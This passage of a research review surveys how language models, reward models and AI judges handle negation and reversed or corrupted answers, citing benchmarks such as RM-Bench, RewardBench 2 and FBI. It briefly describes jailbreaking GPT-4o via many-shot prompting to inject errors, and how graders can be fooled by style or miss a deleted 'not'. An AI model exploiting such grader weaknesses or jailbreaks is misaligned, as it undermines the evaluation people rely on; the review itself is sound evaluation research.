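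Yoon and colleagues found attention heads in Gemma 3 12B that retrieve the original answer and become less active under negation. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The same process occurred in both cases but was weaker in the failures. When the researchers strengthened it in failed cases, the model stopped repeating its answer 42% of the time.

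Yoon and colleagues found that the model mostly promotes a default answer from the right category, largely regardless of what the question excludes, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a representation of the negated phrase itself. The prompts may explain the difference, because "not a gas" leaves only a few alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities.

If the reaction is present but too weak, amplifying it should help. Yoon and colleagues computed training targets of the form

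target = logits(plain) + β × [logits(negated) − logits(plain)],

with β large enough for another answer to beat the original by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence. Training on these targets raised Gemma 3 12B's answer change rate from 58.1% to 96.6% on PopQA, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five benchmarks left out of training. DPO reached 100% on PopQA, but only 43% of its new answers were of the right type, such as a city for a question about cities. It had learned to avoid the old answer without learning what to say instead.

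### "Should" and "should not"

Advice often recommends or prohibits an action. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action.

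By this count, endorsement in four small open models rose from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not". It rose from 25% to 34% in US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% in a group of Chinese models. The small models mostly disagreed with whatever the prompt proposed. They agreed with only 24% of the "should" statements, and the 77% figure means that they agreed with only about 23% of the "should not" statements.

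Human coders read 198 responses. Of the 102 that counted as endorsements, 39 did not support the action, including 25 that opposed it. The robbery case ended with the question "Should he rob the store?", and the prompt never defined what the model was agreeing with, so some models may have written "disagree" to mean that robbery is wrong. Estimates based on the human labels put genuine support across all the models at 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The audit is good evidence that forced yes-or-no answers are unreliable under negation, especially in small models, but weak evidence that "should not" makes models favor the prohibited act.

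Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, report a related audit of 23 models in which the prompt did ask whether the model agreed "with this decision". Some models' answers still counted as endorsements 80% to 97% of the time under negated wording. Reasoning first reduced the swings in some model families but not all. Both audits concern opinions about other people's choices, so neither measures how well models obey a prohibition in their own instructions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that the form of a negated question also matters, with accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning.

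### Learning a claim from its denial

Language models can also mishandle negation during training. Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on documents that presented a claim along with warnings that it was false. Afterward, the models still responded as if the claim were true, an effect the researchers call Negation Neglect. One plausible reason is that a language model learns by predicting every word of a document. The warnings take up only a few sentences, while the rest of the text trains the model to produce the claim.

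The form of a denial seems to matter. In informal experiments described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false did little to reduce models' belief in it. Denials of about the same length reduced belief significantly when they attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject it. Models may handle a denial better when it resembles those in their original training text.

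Developers train reward models to predict preference labels rather than text, so Negation Neglect need not occur during that training. It could still lead a scorer to treat false claims as true, because the underlying language model may have learned those claims from texts that debunk them.

### From answering to grading

Grading is more like judging whether a negated statement is true than like completing a sentence. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six open models true and false negated statements about which country a city is in. Laubrock then compared each model's answers with those of a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

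The probe separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, which had learned only to predict text, but the models' own answers were much less consistent. Laubrock's sensitivity index converts to the chance that a model gives more support to a random true statement than to a random false one. That chance was 100% for the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, but about 71% for OLMo 2 and 27% for Apertus, which is worse than guessing. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, raised OLMo 2 to about 99% and Apertus to 100%.

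Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked the true statement higher less than 20% of the time, because it had learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". In the fine-tuned versions, the same kind of probe was right about 69% of the time for OLMo 2 and 98% for Apertus.

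This result is relevant to reward models because their scoring layer is usually also a linear function of the model's final internal state. That state can encode whether a negated sentence is true while the score depends on something else, such as whether the words belong together. If the preferred answer depends on a negation in only a few training pairs, training does little to make the scoring layer use that information. But Laubrock did not test reward models, and developers usually train the whole model along with the scoring layer, which may correct the problem. Starting from a fine-tuned model should also help.

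The problem can also lie in how a model represents a statement, not only in how it uses that representation. Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the statement, at layer 12, transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's states never transferred more than 23%.

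Failure rates in question answering don't directly predict failure rates in grading. Yoon and colleagues' models had to produce a replacement answer, whereas a grader only has to assess an answer it is given. But the questions in that study were short, and a grader may have to notice one "not" in several hundred words.

Zhou and colleagues' sensitivity measure is the closest parallel to the difference in score between an answer and its reversal, since both compare a model's output on two texts that differ by a negation. Sensitivity was above 95% even in models that got about half of the negated prompts wrong. If reward models and AI judges behave similarly, they will usually rank the two versions correctly, but often by so little that differences in tone or length could change the ranking.

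## Reward models given answers with reversed or corrupted content

A search of recent research papers found no direct test of whether reward models notice negation, although one may exist. A simple test would insert or delete "not" in otherwise identical answers, score both versions with current reward models, and compare the difference in scores with the difference for harmless paraphrases. The nearest studies instead put a negation in an image prompt, added factual errors to an answer, contradicted a source document, or damaged a mathematical argument.

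### The closest tests of negation

The closest evidence comes from image generation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests scorers that rate how well a generated image fits its prompt. For the six that output a similarity or reward score, it compares their rankings with human rankings using Kendall's τ multiplied by 100, where 100 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 means the opposite order. Across these six scorers, τ ranged from 20.5 to 49.1 when the prompt asked for one thing to appear, and from −22.2 to 20.7 when it asked for one thing to be absent.

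A negative value means that a scorer tended to give higher scores to the images people ranked lower. A scorer that mostly matches words to image content would do this, since the prompt "a street with no cars" mentions cars. However, the negation here is in the prompt, not in the image the scorer grades, and image scorers often process prompts with much smaller text models than those behind chat reward models. The study shows that a scorer can agree fairly well with people until a negation appears, but it is weak evidence about how often text reward models fail.

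A small demonstration with text is more encouraging. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model, based on Qwen3-32B and trained so that its score partway through an answer predicts the final score. When the question was the capital of Italy, the plain answer "Rome" scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" made the score drop, then partly recover once the phrase turned out to be true. The false addition "also known as The City of Love" lowered the score, as did "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia. The model therefore reacted to a change of a few words, but only one question was tested, and its answer is very well known.

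Reward models may also misjudge reversals that swap in an antonym because of how they score pleasant and unpleasant words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines how ten reward models score one-word answers to a request for the "greatest thing ever". Pleasant words scored higher, as they should for that request. But in eight of the ten models, the score also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. If the same holds inside longer answers, a reward model would separate "good" from "excellent" more sharply than "risky" from "deadly". It might also reward changing "dangerous" to "safe" because "safe" is more pleasant. This would be most harmful in warnings, where the correct answer is the unpleasant one.

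### RM-Bench: a wrong answer in a better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which a correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin is a 50.2% preference for the correct answer. Adding a closing remark about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

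That example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The benchmark itself covers four domains, and only one of them uses injected errors:

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer to a factual question | The same answer with factual errors injected |
| Maths | 529 | A correct solution by GPT-4o | An incorrect solution by GPT-4o |
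| Code | 228 | A program that passes its tests | A program that fails them |
| Safety | 441 | A refusal of a harmful request, or help with a harmless one | Help with the harmful request, or a refusal of the harmless one |

Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to inject the errors by filling its prompt with many examples of the unwanted behavior, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was right and the altered one contained an error. Fewer than 200 of the 519 candidate prompts passed this check.

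Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o wrote the plain version by removing the Markdown and the concise one by summarising. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine pairings per prompt:

| Correct answer is | Wrong answer is concise | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed with Markdown |
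|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy split, the correct answer has the richer style, so a model that scores long, formatted text higher gets these pairs right. The hard split gives the richer style to the wrong answer. The normal split compares answers in the same style and is the closest to a test of small edits.

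Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, lists scores for newer models. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tested in 2024* | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
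| *Listed in 2026* | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024, but its easy and hard scores differ by 42.4 points. Both splits use the same answers with the styles exchanged, so the exchange must have changed which answer the model scored higher in at least 42% of comparisons. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, probably because it favors short answers. A bias toward long answers is therefore common but not universal.

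Scores also vary widely between domains. Across all nine pairings, the same Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. On the hard split it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, far worse than guessing. Safety pairs compare a refusal with a compliant answer, so the two answers differ almost completely, and a high score there is little evidence that the model notices small edits. Without safety, the model's overall average falls from 70.1% to 61.5%.

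Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer several scores, including one for correctness, but its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same four preference datasets and found that the DPO models' implicit rewards were 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate. These rewards compare each answer's probability with its probability under the starting model. Without this comparison, the DPO models did worse than the ordinary ones on all four datasets. The comparison probably helps because it cancels much of the credit an answer would get just for being typical text. All of these models were small by today's standards, and none scored above 63%.

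Newer reward models do much better. The best model's error rate on the hard split is 6.5%, compared with 53.4% for the 2024 leader, and both have 8 billion parameters. Training data probably made much of the difference. The best model was trained on 40 million preference pairs. *Patterning in Practice* reports that a baseline 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on an older Skywork dataset, still reached only 42.4% accuracy on the hard split.

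The highest scores may overstate how well models detect small edits. RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so developers may have tuned their models to it, directly or through similar training data. Its paired answers also differ by more than a minimal edit. In chat, the wrong answers in the two detailed styles are about 16% longer than the correct ones, and the concise versions are separately written summaries. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can detect a deleted "not" in the middle of a long answer.

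### Errors made on request and errors made by accident

A language model told to make a mistake may make a different kind of mistake from one trying to answer correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds, which let the researchers compare them. For the factuality test, nine language models answered real users' questions, sometimes with an instruction to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. A reward model passes an item if it scores the one accurate answer above all three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would pass 25% of items.

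Malik and colleagues built three versions of the test, using accidental ("natural") errors, requested ("induced") errors and a mixture of both. Reward models struggled most with the natural errors. Malik and colleagues concluded that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, but did not publish the size of the difference. The final test mixes 213 natural answers with 269 induced ones.

The most plausible explanation is that reward models have learned many of the same facts as the models that write the answers. A model instructed to give a wrong answer has to change a fact it has learned, and a reward model built on a similar language model has probably learned that fact too. An accidental error often comes from a misconception, which the reward model may also have learned. If so, tests that use artificially edited answers, such as ones with a "not" deleted, overstate how well reward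 models catch the mistakes that matter in practice.

One-word reversals may still be hard to detect. A model that writes a whole answer under an odd instruction may leave other signs, such as strange phrasing or several errors, while deleting one word leaves very few. The selection process also favors errors that language models can detect, because an error that both GPT-4o and Claude missed would not count as an error. Tang and Qu found that this kind of filtering made grammar tests easier for models, and the same could happen here.

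Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, scored 84.6% on factuality, which requires picking one answer from four, and 95.0% on RM-Bench's normal split, which requires picking one from two. The two results are compatible because picking from four is harder. A model that wins each comparison 94.6% of the time, with independent errors, beats all three wrong answers 84.6% of the time.

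The same model scored 98.4% on a domain called Focus, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, for example, the wrong answers describe its effects on international relations or the environment. Reward models are evidently very good at noticing off-topic answers, but this doesn't help them detect a reversed answer, because it is as relevant as the original.

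The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests whether score margins are large enough, which accuracy alone can't show. Its 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have many correct answers. For full marks, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must be wider than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. The standardised margin uses the same idea. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.2% on Ties, while the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3-4B scored 67.4%. A similar test for reversals would require the score drop from "should not combine" to "should combine" to exceed the spread in scores among several correct phrasings of the warning.

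A reward model's performance also depends on the model it is trained from. Laubrock's results suggested that an instruction-trained model would represent negated statements better than a base model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from both kinds of model on the same preference data. With Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the instruction-trained version raised the average score by 7.9 points (from 64.9 to 72.8) but the factuality score by only 2.3. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the gains were 5.1 points overall and 4.8 on factuality. Instruction training seems to help reward models in general, but how much it helps them catch false statements varies.

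They also found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model. This bias mostly cancels when a reward model compares an answer with its edited copy, because the same model wrote nearly all of both. The bias remains when the answers have different authors, which is another reason to expect reward models to do better on edited pairs than in ordinary use.

### When the source and the facts disagree

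The wrong answers in the studies above were factually false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates what is true from what a document claims. Its documents average about 264 words, and each presents a claim, sometimes false or offensive, as the finding of a large study. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, while an unfaithful one may soften, correct or silently reverse it.

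They scored such answers with the 8-billion-parameter reward model from Tulu 3, an openly published training project by the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 940 items, they used fixed templates to write one faithful and one unfaithful answer, first as a reply to a question and then as a summary. This gave 1,880 pairs, and the two answers in each pair were similar in length, tone and fluency. The margin here is the faithful answer's score minus the unfaithful one's.

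| Content of the source | Pairs | Mean margin | Faithful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements contrary to fact | 104 | −1.06 | 23.1% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 104 | 0.10 | 50.0% |
| Scientific misinformation | 104 | 0.60 | 68.3% |
| Social bias | 204 | 0.68 | 71.6% |
| Direct social bias | 360 | 1.07 | 93.9% |
| Maths reasoning | 110 | 0.99 | 84.5% |
| Hard maths reasoning | 282 | 2.11 | 95.7% |
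| Political, historical and open scientific questions | 612 | 3.23 | 97.4% |

On open questions, where no settled fact could influence its choice, the reward model almost always preferred the answer that matched the source. This is good evidence that it can tell a claim from an altered version when little else differs. On the four kinds of unsafe content combined, it preferred the matching answer 78.6% of the time, and the mean margin was 0.78, about a quarter of the margin on open questions.

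The first row is the most informative for reversals. When the source contradicted a known fact, the reward model preferred the unfaithful answer in about 77% of pairs. It detected the difference, since otherwise it would have split the pairs about evenly, but it favored the facts it had learned during training over the source. That would be right for scoring general accuracy but is wrong for scoring summaries. It also suggests that a reference text will not always determine the score when it conflicts with what the model has learned.

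On health misinformation, the model split evenly between the two versions, but it still gave the two answers in most pairs clearly different scores. The mean margin was 0.10 with a p-value of 0.47 over 104 pairs, which implies that individual margins had a spread of about 1.4 points. Some of that spread may come from mixing two answer formats, and some from a conflict between repeating the source and avoiding a harmful claim. Directional accuracy alone would not distinguish this model from one that gave both answers in every pair nearly equal scores.

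Zahraei and colleagues also ran the comparison on real answers from language models. On safety content, the average margin was slightly negative (−0.071) and not statistically significant. They attribute the different result to the reward model scoring the real unfaithful answers higher for being fluent, well-organised corrections. They also checked answers sampled during DPO training. The margin on safety content was negative at every step for both models, although for one model it was significant at only four of ten steps.

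The templated pairs are better for testing whether the reward model detects a change in content, while the real answers better indicate what it would reward during training. On the real answers, the preference for faithful answers disappeared. These results come from one fairly small reward model, and the unfaithful answers were not strict one-word reversals.

### Errors inside a chain of reasoning

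A single flipped sign can make a mathematical solution wrong, so reasoning is a natural place to test small edits. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) corrupted different parts of the input and measured how the scores changed. Removing the question barely affected the scores, while changing numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning affected them a lot.

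If a model checks whether a solution answers the question, removing the question should change its scores. The pattern fits a model that checks whether the parts of the text agree with one another. Such a model would catch the ibuprofen advice with only "not" deleted but would tend to miss the coherent reversal. A more charitable explanation is that a full solution usually restates much of the problem, so the reward model may lose little information when the question is removed.

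Process reward models score each step of a solution rather than only the whole, which should make a local error easier to find. PRMBench, by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), tests them on 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. Most of its items are correct solutions that a language model has altered to introduce a specific kind of error. Some altered steps are false, some contradict another step, and some look correct but contain a subtle error.

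The main measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps. An F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the relevant steps and raises few false alarms. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) gives a full breakdown for one model, Skywork-PRM-7B, which accepted 88.5% of correct steps but caught only 42.7% of wrong ones. Its F1 scores were 89.2 for correct steps and 40.9 for wrong steps, giving a PRMScore of 65.1.

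Overall, it classified 81.7% of steps correctly. These figures imply that about 85% of the steps were themselves correct, so a model that approved every step would have been more accurate. They also imply that about six in ten of the steps it flagged as wrong were correct.

Other process reward models tested there were not much better. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 overall, with 67.3 on steps that contradict each other and 69.1 on subtle traps. The researchers then trained a version with extra data from planning problems, whose steps a program can verify. This raised the overall score to 67.5, the contradiction score to 69.1 and the subtle trap score to 70.5. These are small models with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, scoring each step separately does not guarantee that a model will detect an incorrect step.

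### How far scores move when the meaning stays the same

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built reWordBench to measure how harmless edits change a reward model's rankings. It alters the prompts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with what Malik and colleagues describe as surface-level perturbations, such as typos and paraphrases. These edits don't change which answer is better, so a robust reward model should keep its rankings.

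Leading reward models often failed to notice small edits that reversed an answer's meaning. Their accuracy dropped substantially after even minor changes, in some cases to well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random noise in the scores could lower accuracy to 50% but no further, so a lower figure means that the change in wording systematically shifted scores toward the worse answer.

*DynaCF* (2026) defines a similar measure for single pairs. It keeps the question and the rejected answer fixed, and replaces the preferred answer with a version that has the same content but a neutral format, length or tone. If m is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one before the change and m′ its lead afterward, the sensitivity of the pair depends on

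Δ = |m − m′|

and on whether m′ is below zero, which would mean that the preference has flipped. Researchers could apply the same formula to reversals with the opposite expectation. For a neutral rewrite, Δ should be small and the preference should hold. For a reversal of the preferred answer, Δ should be large, and the preference should flip if the rejected answer is at least harmless.

To try to fix the instability, Wu and colleagues added to the usual training on preferences by training reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. This also made the models more robust to other kinds of change, and it roughly halved the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, one of the harder parts of RewardBench.

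Paraphrase training could make a model better or worse at detecting reversals. In the invented example of the medical judge, harmless rewording moves scores by 0.70 points and reversing the advice moves them by 0.24. If training cuts the rewording effect to 0.35 and the reversal effect to 0.20, the standardised margin rises from 0.34 to 0.57. A correct answer is then more likely to beat a differently worded wrong one, even though the raw margin has shrunk. If training instead cuts the reversal effect to 0.10, the standardised margin falls to 0.29 and the correct answer becomes less likely to win than it was before training.

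The quality of the paraphrases probably decides which of these happens. A paraphrasing program that occasionally turns "should not be combined" into "can be combined" would train the reward model to give both the same score. Adding explicit reversals to the training data, a form of counterfactual training, would train it to score them differently. A model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly robust to paraphrase, so reports of such robustness should also measure how the model scores reversals.

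### Searching for edits that flip a preference

All these tests fix the edit in advance and then look at the score. Contrastive explanations work in the other direction: they start from a preference that a reward model has expressed and search for changes that would overturn it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reproduces the prompts that Jiang and colleagues (2025) used for this. The procedure has four steps:

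1. Take a question and two answers, A and B, where the reward model scores A higher.
2. Name an attribute that might explain the preference, such as accuracy, and the words in the answers that seem relevant to it.
3. Ask a language model to make A worse in that one respect, or B better, while changing nothing else.
4. Score the edited answers. If the preference flips, the edit is a counterfactual explanation of the original verdict.

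Suppose A, the warning against combining ibuprofen with warfarin, scores 4.0, and B, a vague suggestion to ask a pharmacist, scores 3.1. An edit to A's accuracy turns it into the coherent reversal, which says the drugs are safe to combine. If A's score falls to 2.5, B now wins, so the content of the advice decided the preference. If it falls only to 3.8, the dangerous answer still beats the harmless one. A second edit that keeps the original warning but removes its confident tone might then flip the preference, which would show that the reward model had been rewarding the tone.

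Like the flip rate, this method shows when a reversed answer still scores higher than a real competing answer, which directional accuracy can miss. Repeating the search over many questions and attributes would show which kinds of edit tend to have little or no effect on a reward model's scores.

The method has three weaknesses. The editing model may change more than the named attribute, so a flip could have several causes. The prompts tell the editing model to make the answer better or worse, but someone who knows the subject still needs to check that it did. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the reward model may be insensitive to accuracy or the editing model may not have found the right words to change.

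## AI judges given answers with reversed or corrupted content

Researchers have tested AI judges on reversals more directly than they have tested reward models. A 2024 benchmark includes 91 answers in which one fact is negated, and judges of that time missed many of these negations unless they had a correct answer to compare with. Studies of newer judges use somewhat different tasks, such as rating how similar two texts are or checking whether an answer agrees with its source.

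### Ninety-one negated facts

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built the FBI benchmark to find out which kinds of error judges overlook. GPT-4-turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers, introducing one kind of error at a time. Seventeen graduate students checked the edits and counted an answer as damaged only if the edit should lower its score. This produced 1,884 damaged answers in 22 categories, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas, and 516 harmless rewrites such as paraphrases. On average, the judges missed the errors in more than half of the damaged answers.

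The "opposite fact" category is the closest to a meaning-reversing edit. An edit in this category might change "will have" to "won't have". The table shows how well GPT-4-turbo detected these edits with eleven grading prompts. When it graded one answer at a time, an edit counted as detected if the edited answer scored lower than the original. When it compared the two answers, it had to choose the original in both orders. When it was given the original answer as a reference, it had to score the edited answer below 10 out of 10.

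| What GPT-4-turbo had to do | Negated facts detected | Harmless rewrites that affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Grade one answer* | | |
| Score only | 43% | 17% |
| Explanation and score | 53% | 29% |
| With a rubric | 35% | 4% |
| On a named criterion | 35% | 4% |
| On a named criterion, with a rubric | 31% | 3% |
| *Compare two answers* | | |
| Verdict only | 60% | 7% |
| Explanation and verdict | 43% | 26% |
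| With detailed rules | 35% | 26% |
| On a named criterion | 67% | 29% |
| On a named criterion, with detailed rules | 73% | 28% |
| *Grade against a reference* | 100% | 37% |

The last column shows how often judges reacted to harmless rewrites, as a check on the detection rates in the column before it. Asking for an explanation raised detection from 43% to 53%, but it also raised the reaction to harmless rewrites from 17% to 29%, so the gain could be noise. Judges given rubric prompts detected the fewest negations and hardly reacted to harmless rewrites. Their scale ran only from 1 to 3, which leaves little room for one wrong fact to lower the score, and widening it to 5 points helped slightly. Simply asking which answer was better gave a good balance, with 60% detection and a 7% reaction to harmless rewrites. However, the harmless rewrites are a demanding control, because many of them paraphrase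 the entire answer, while the negation changes one fact in a long text.

GPT-4-turbo never chose the negated answer in both orders with any comparison prompt. When it failed, it either declared a tie or changed its verdict with the order of the answers. When it had to explain its verdict, it chose the original 39 times, declared a tie 3 times and gave inconsistent verdicts 48 times. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models completing sentences, which usually reacted to negation in the right direction but often too weakly to decide the outcome.

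The other judges did worse. The next table gives results for judges grading one answer with the explanation prompt and comparing two answers with the prompt that includes a criterion and rules. Doddapaneni and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus only on single answers because of its cost. Percentages cover the answers with a usable result, which were only 64 of the 91 in Llama's comparisons.

| Judge | One answer: lower score | Two answers: original chosen | Reference: below 10 | Reference: below 8 |
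|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 53% | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 45% | 96% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 22% | 100% | 35% |

If any score below 10 counts as detection, the results with a reference look nearly perfect. But Llama 3 70B also scored 87% of the harmless rewrites below 10, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67% of them below 10, so the last column is more informative. Even with the correct answer in the prompt, both models gave most of the negated answers at least 8 out of 10, which would pass in many applications.

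Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for grading, did worst with a reference answer. Using rubrics written for each type of task, it gave full marks to 57% of the negated answers but only 38% of the harmless rewrites. The rewrites came from all kinds of answers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the model responded to meaning.

Sometimes a judge pointed out an error without lowering the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues took 904 edits that had not lowered GPT-4-turbo's score and had GPT-3.5-turbo check whether GPT-4-turbo's explanations reported any error. It found reported errors in 140 explanations, including those for 6 of the 42 missed negations and 47 of the 124 missed reasoning errors. Because any error counted, some of them may have been unrelated to the edit. Even with those included, reading the explanations instead of the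 scores would not have caught most of the missed edits.

With the explanation prompt, GPT-4-turbo missed 46% of negated facts, a lower rate than in the other five categories of factual error (51% to 64%). It missed only 23% of calculation errors, perhaps because a judge can redo a calculation using only the text it is given.

All of these judges are long out of date, so their detection rates are weak evidence about current models. Each rate for negated facts also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The large differences between grading methods, particularly the benefit of providing a reference, are more likely to hold for newer judges.

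### One negated sentence in a longer passage

In the similarity test by Aksoy and colleagues, AI judges compared a passage with a copy containing one altered sentence and scored how similar the two were from 0 to 100. The judges were mostly newer models: GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

All seven judges gave negation the lowest scores, followed by a swapped name and then by an exchange of "and" and "or". This is a clear change from older metrics such as BLEURT, which barely reacted to negation. But the scores for negation varied widely between judges. When comparing a single-sentence passage with its negation, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 each gave an average similarity score of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 52. Neither figure is wrong, because the prompt gave credit for a shared topic, but the same score means different things from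 different judges.

Longer passages dilute the change. If every sentence counted equally and the altered one earned nothing, a passage of k sentences would score

100 × (k − 1) / k,

which is 90 for ten sentences and about 95 for nineteen. Averaged over the three kinds of edit, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above this line at every length, while GPT-4o scored below it at nearly every length. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs at least 90, and GPT-4o gave 16% of pairs at least 90. A filter that accepts any copy scoring 90 or more would let almost every negation through with GPT-5.6 Sol and stop most of them with GPT-4o.

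A high similarity score is reasonable for a nineteen-sentence passage when eighteen sentences are unchanged. But giving a high score would be a serious fault in a grader of medical advice, because one reversed sentence can make the whole answer dangerous. Aksoy and colleagues did not test whether judges also average over sentences when they grade quality. The FBI results suggest that some older judges did something similar, because many long answers with a negated fact kept their score.

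Two judges, GPT-4o and Gemma 4, scored passages lower when the altered sentence was in the first half rather than the second, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. For the other five, the difference was about one point at most. GPT-4o's scores differed even more, by up to 16.5 points, between passages with a negated first sentence and those with a negated last sentence. A grader with this bias would penalise a reversed warning more at the start of an answer than at the end, although a reader could act on it in either place.

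The judges also gave altered sentences lower scores when the surrounding sentences were related than when they were unrelated. For negation, Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed this effect mainly in their lowest scores. Switching to unrelated sentences raised the lowest tenth of Gemma 4's scores by about 30 points and the lowest tenth of Claude Sonnet 5's by about 15, but raised scores in the upper part of the range by 5 points or less. Both judges therefore seem to have reacted most strongly to a minority of negations that clashed badly with the rest of the passage.

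The prompt changed the scores as well. The original prompt divided the scale into four bands and described each. GPT-4o gave 78% of negated passages one of six scores at the edges of these bands: 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76. With such a judge, a small change in meaning may lower the score by 25 points or not at all, depending on whether it moves the passage into another band.

Aksoy and colleagues tried three other prompts with Gemma 4. Removing the bands raised its average score for negated passages from 81 to 91 and cut the effect of position from 6.0 points to 0.9. A rubric that reserved the top of the scale for equivalent texts lowered the average to 64. Negation received the lowest scores under all three prompts.

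The fourth prompt had Gemma 4 break each passage into facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and a program then counted how many facts the two passages shared. Gemma 4 often extracted different facts from the same text on different passes, which made this seemingly more rigorous method unreliable. Two identical passages scored 58 on average, whereas with the other prompts they scored 100 in over 99% of cases. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time. Comparing a text with itself is an easy check that any such method should pass before anyone uses it to look for reversals.

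The study has no paraphrase control, so its similarity scores for reversals are hard to interpret. A score of 52 between a sentence and its negation would suggest that the judge noticed the reversal if harmless paraphrases scored 98, but that it barely did if they scored 60. Every negation also added a "not", so the judge could have been reacting to the word rather than the change in meaning. Negated antonyms would help test this, because a judge that understands the sentences should score "is safe" and "is not unsafe" as highly similar.

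### Missing the contradiction or missing the fact

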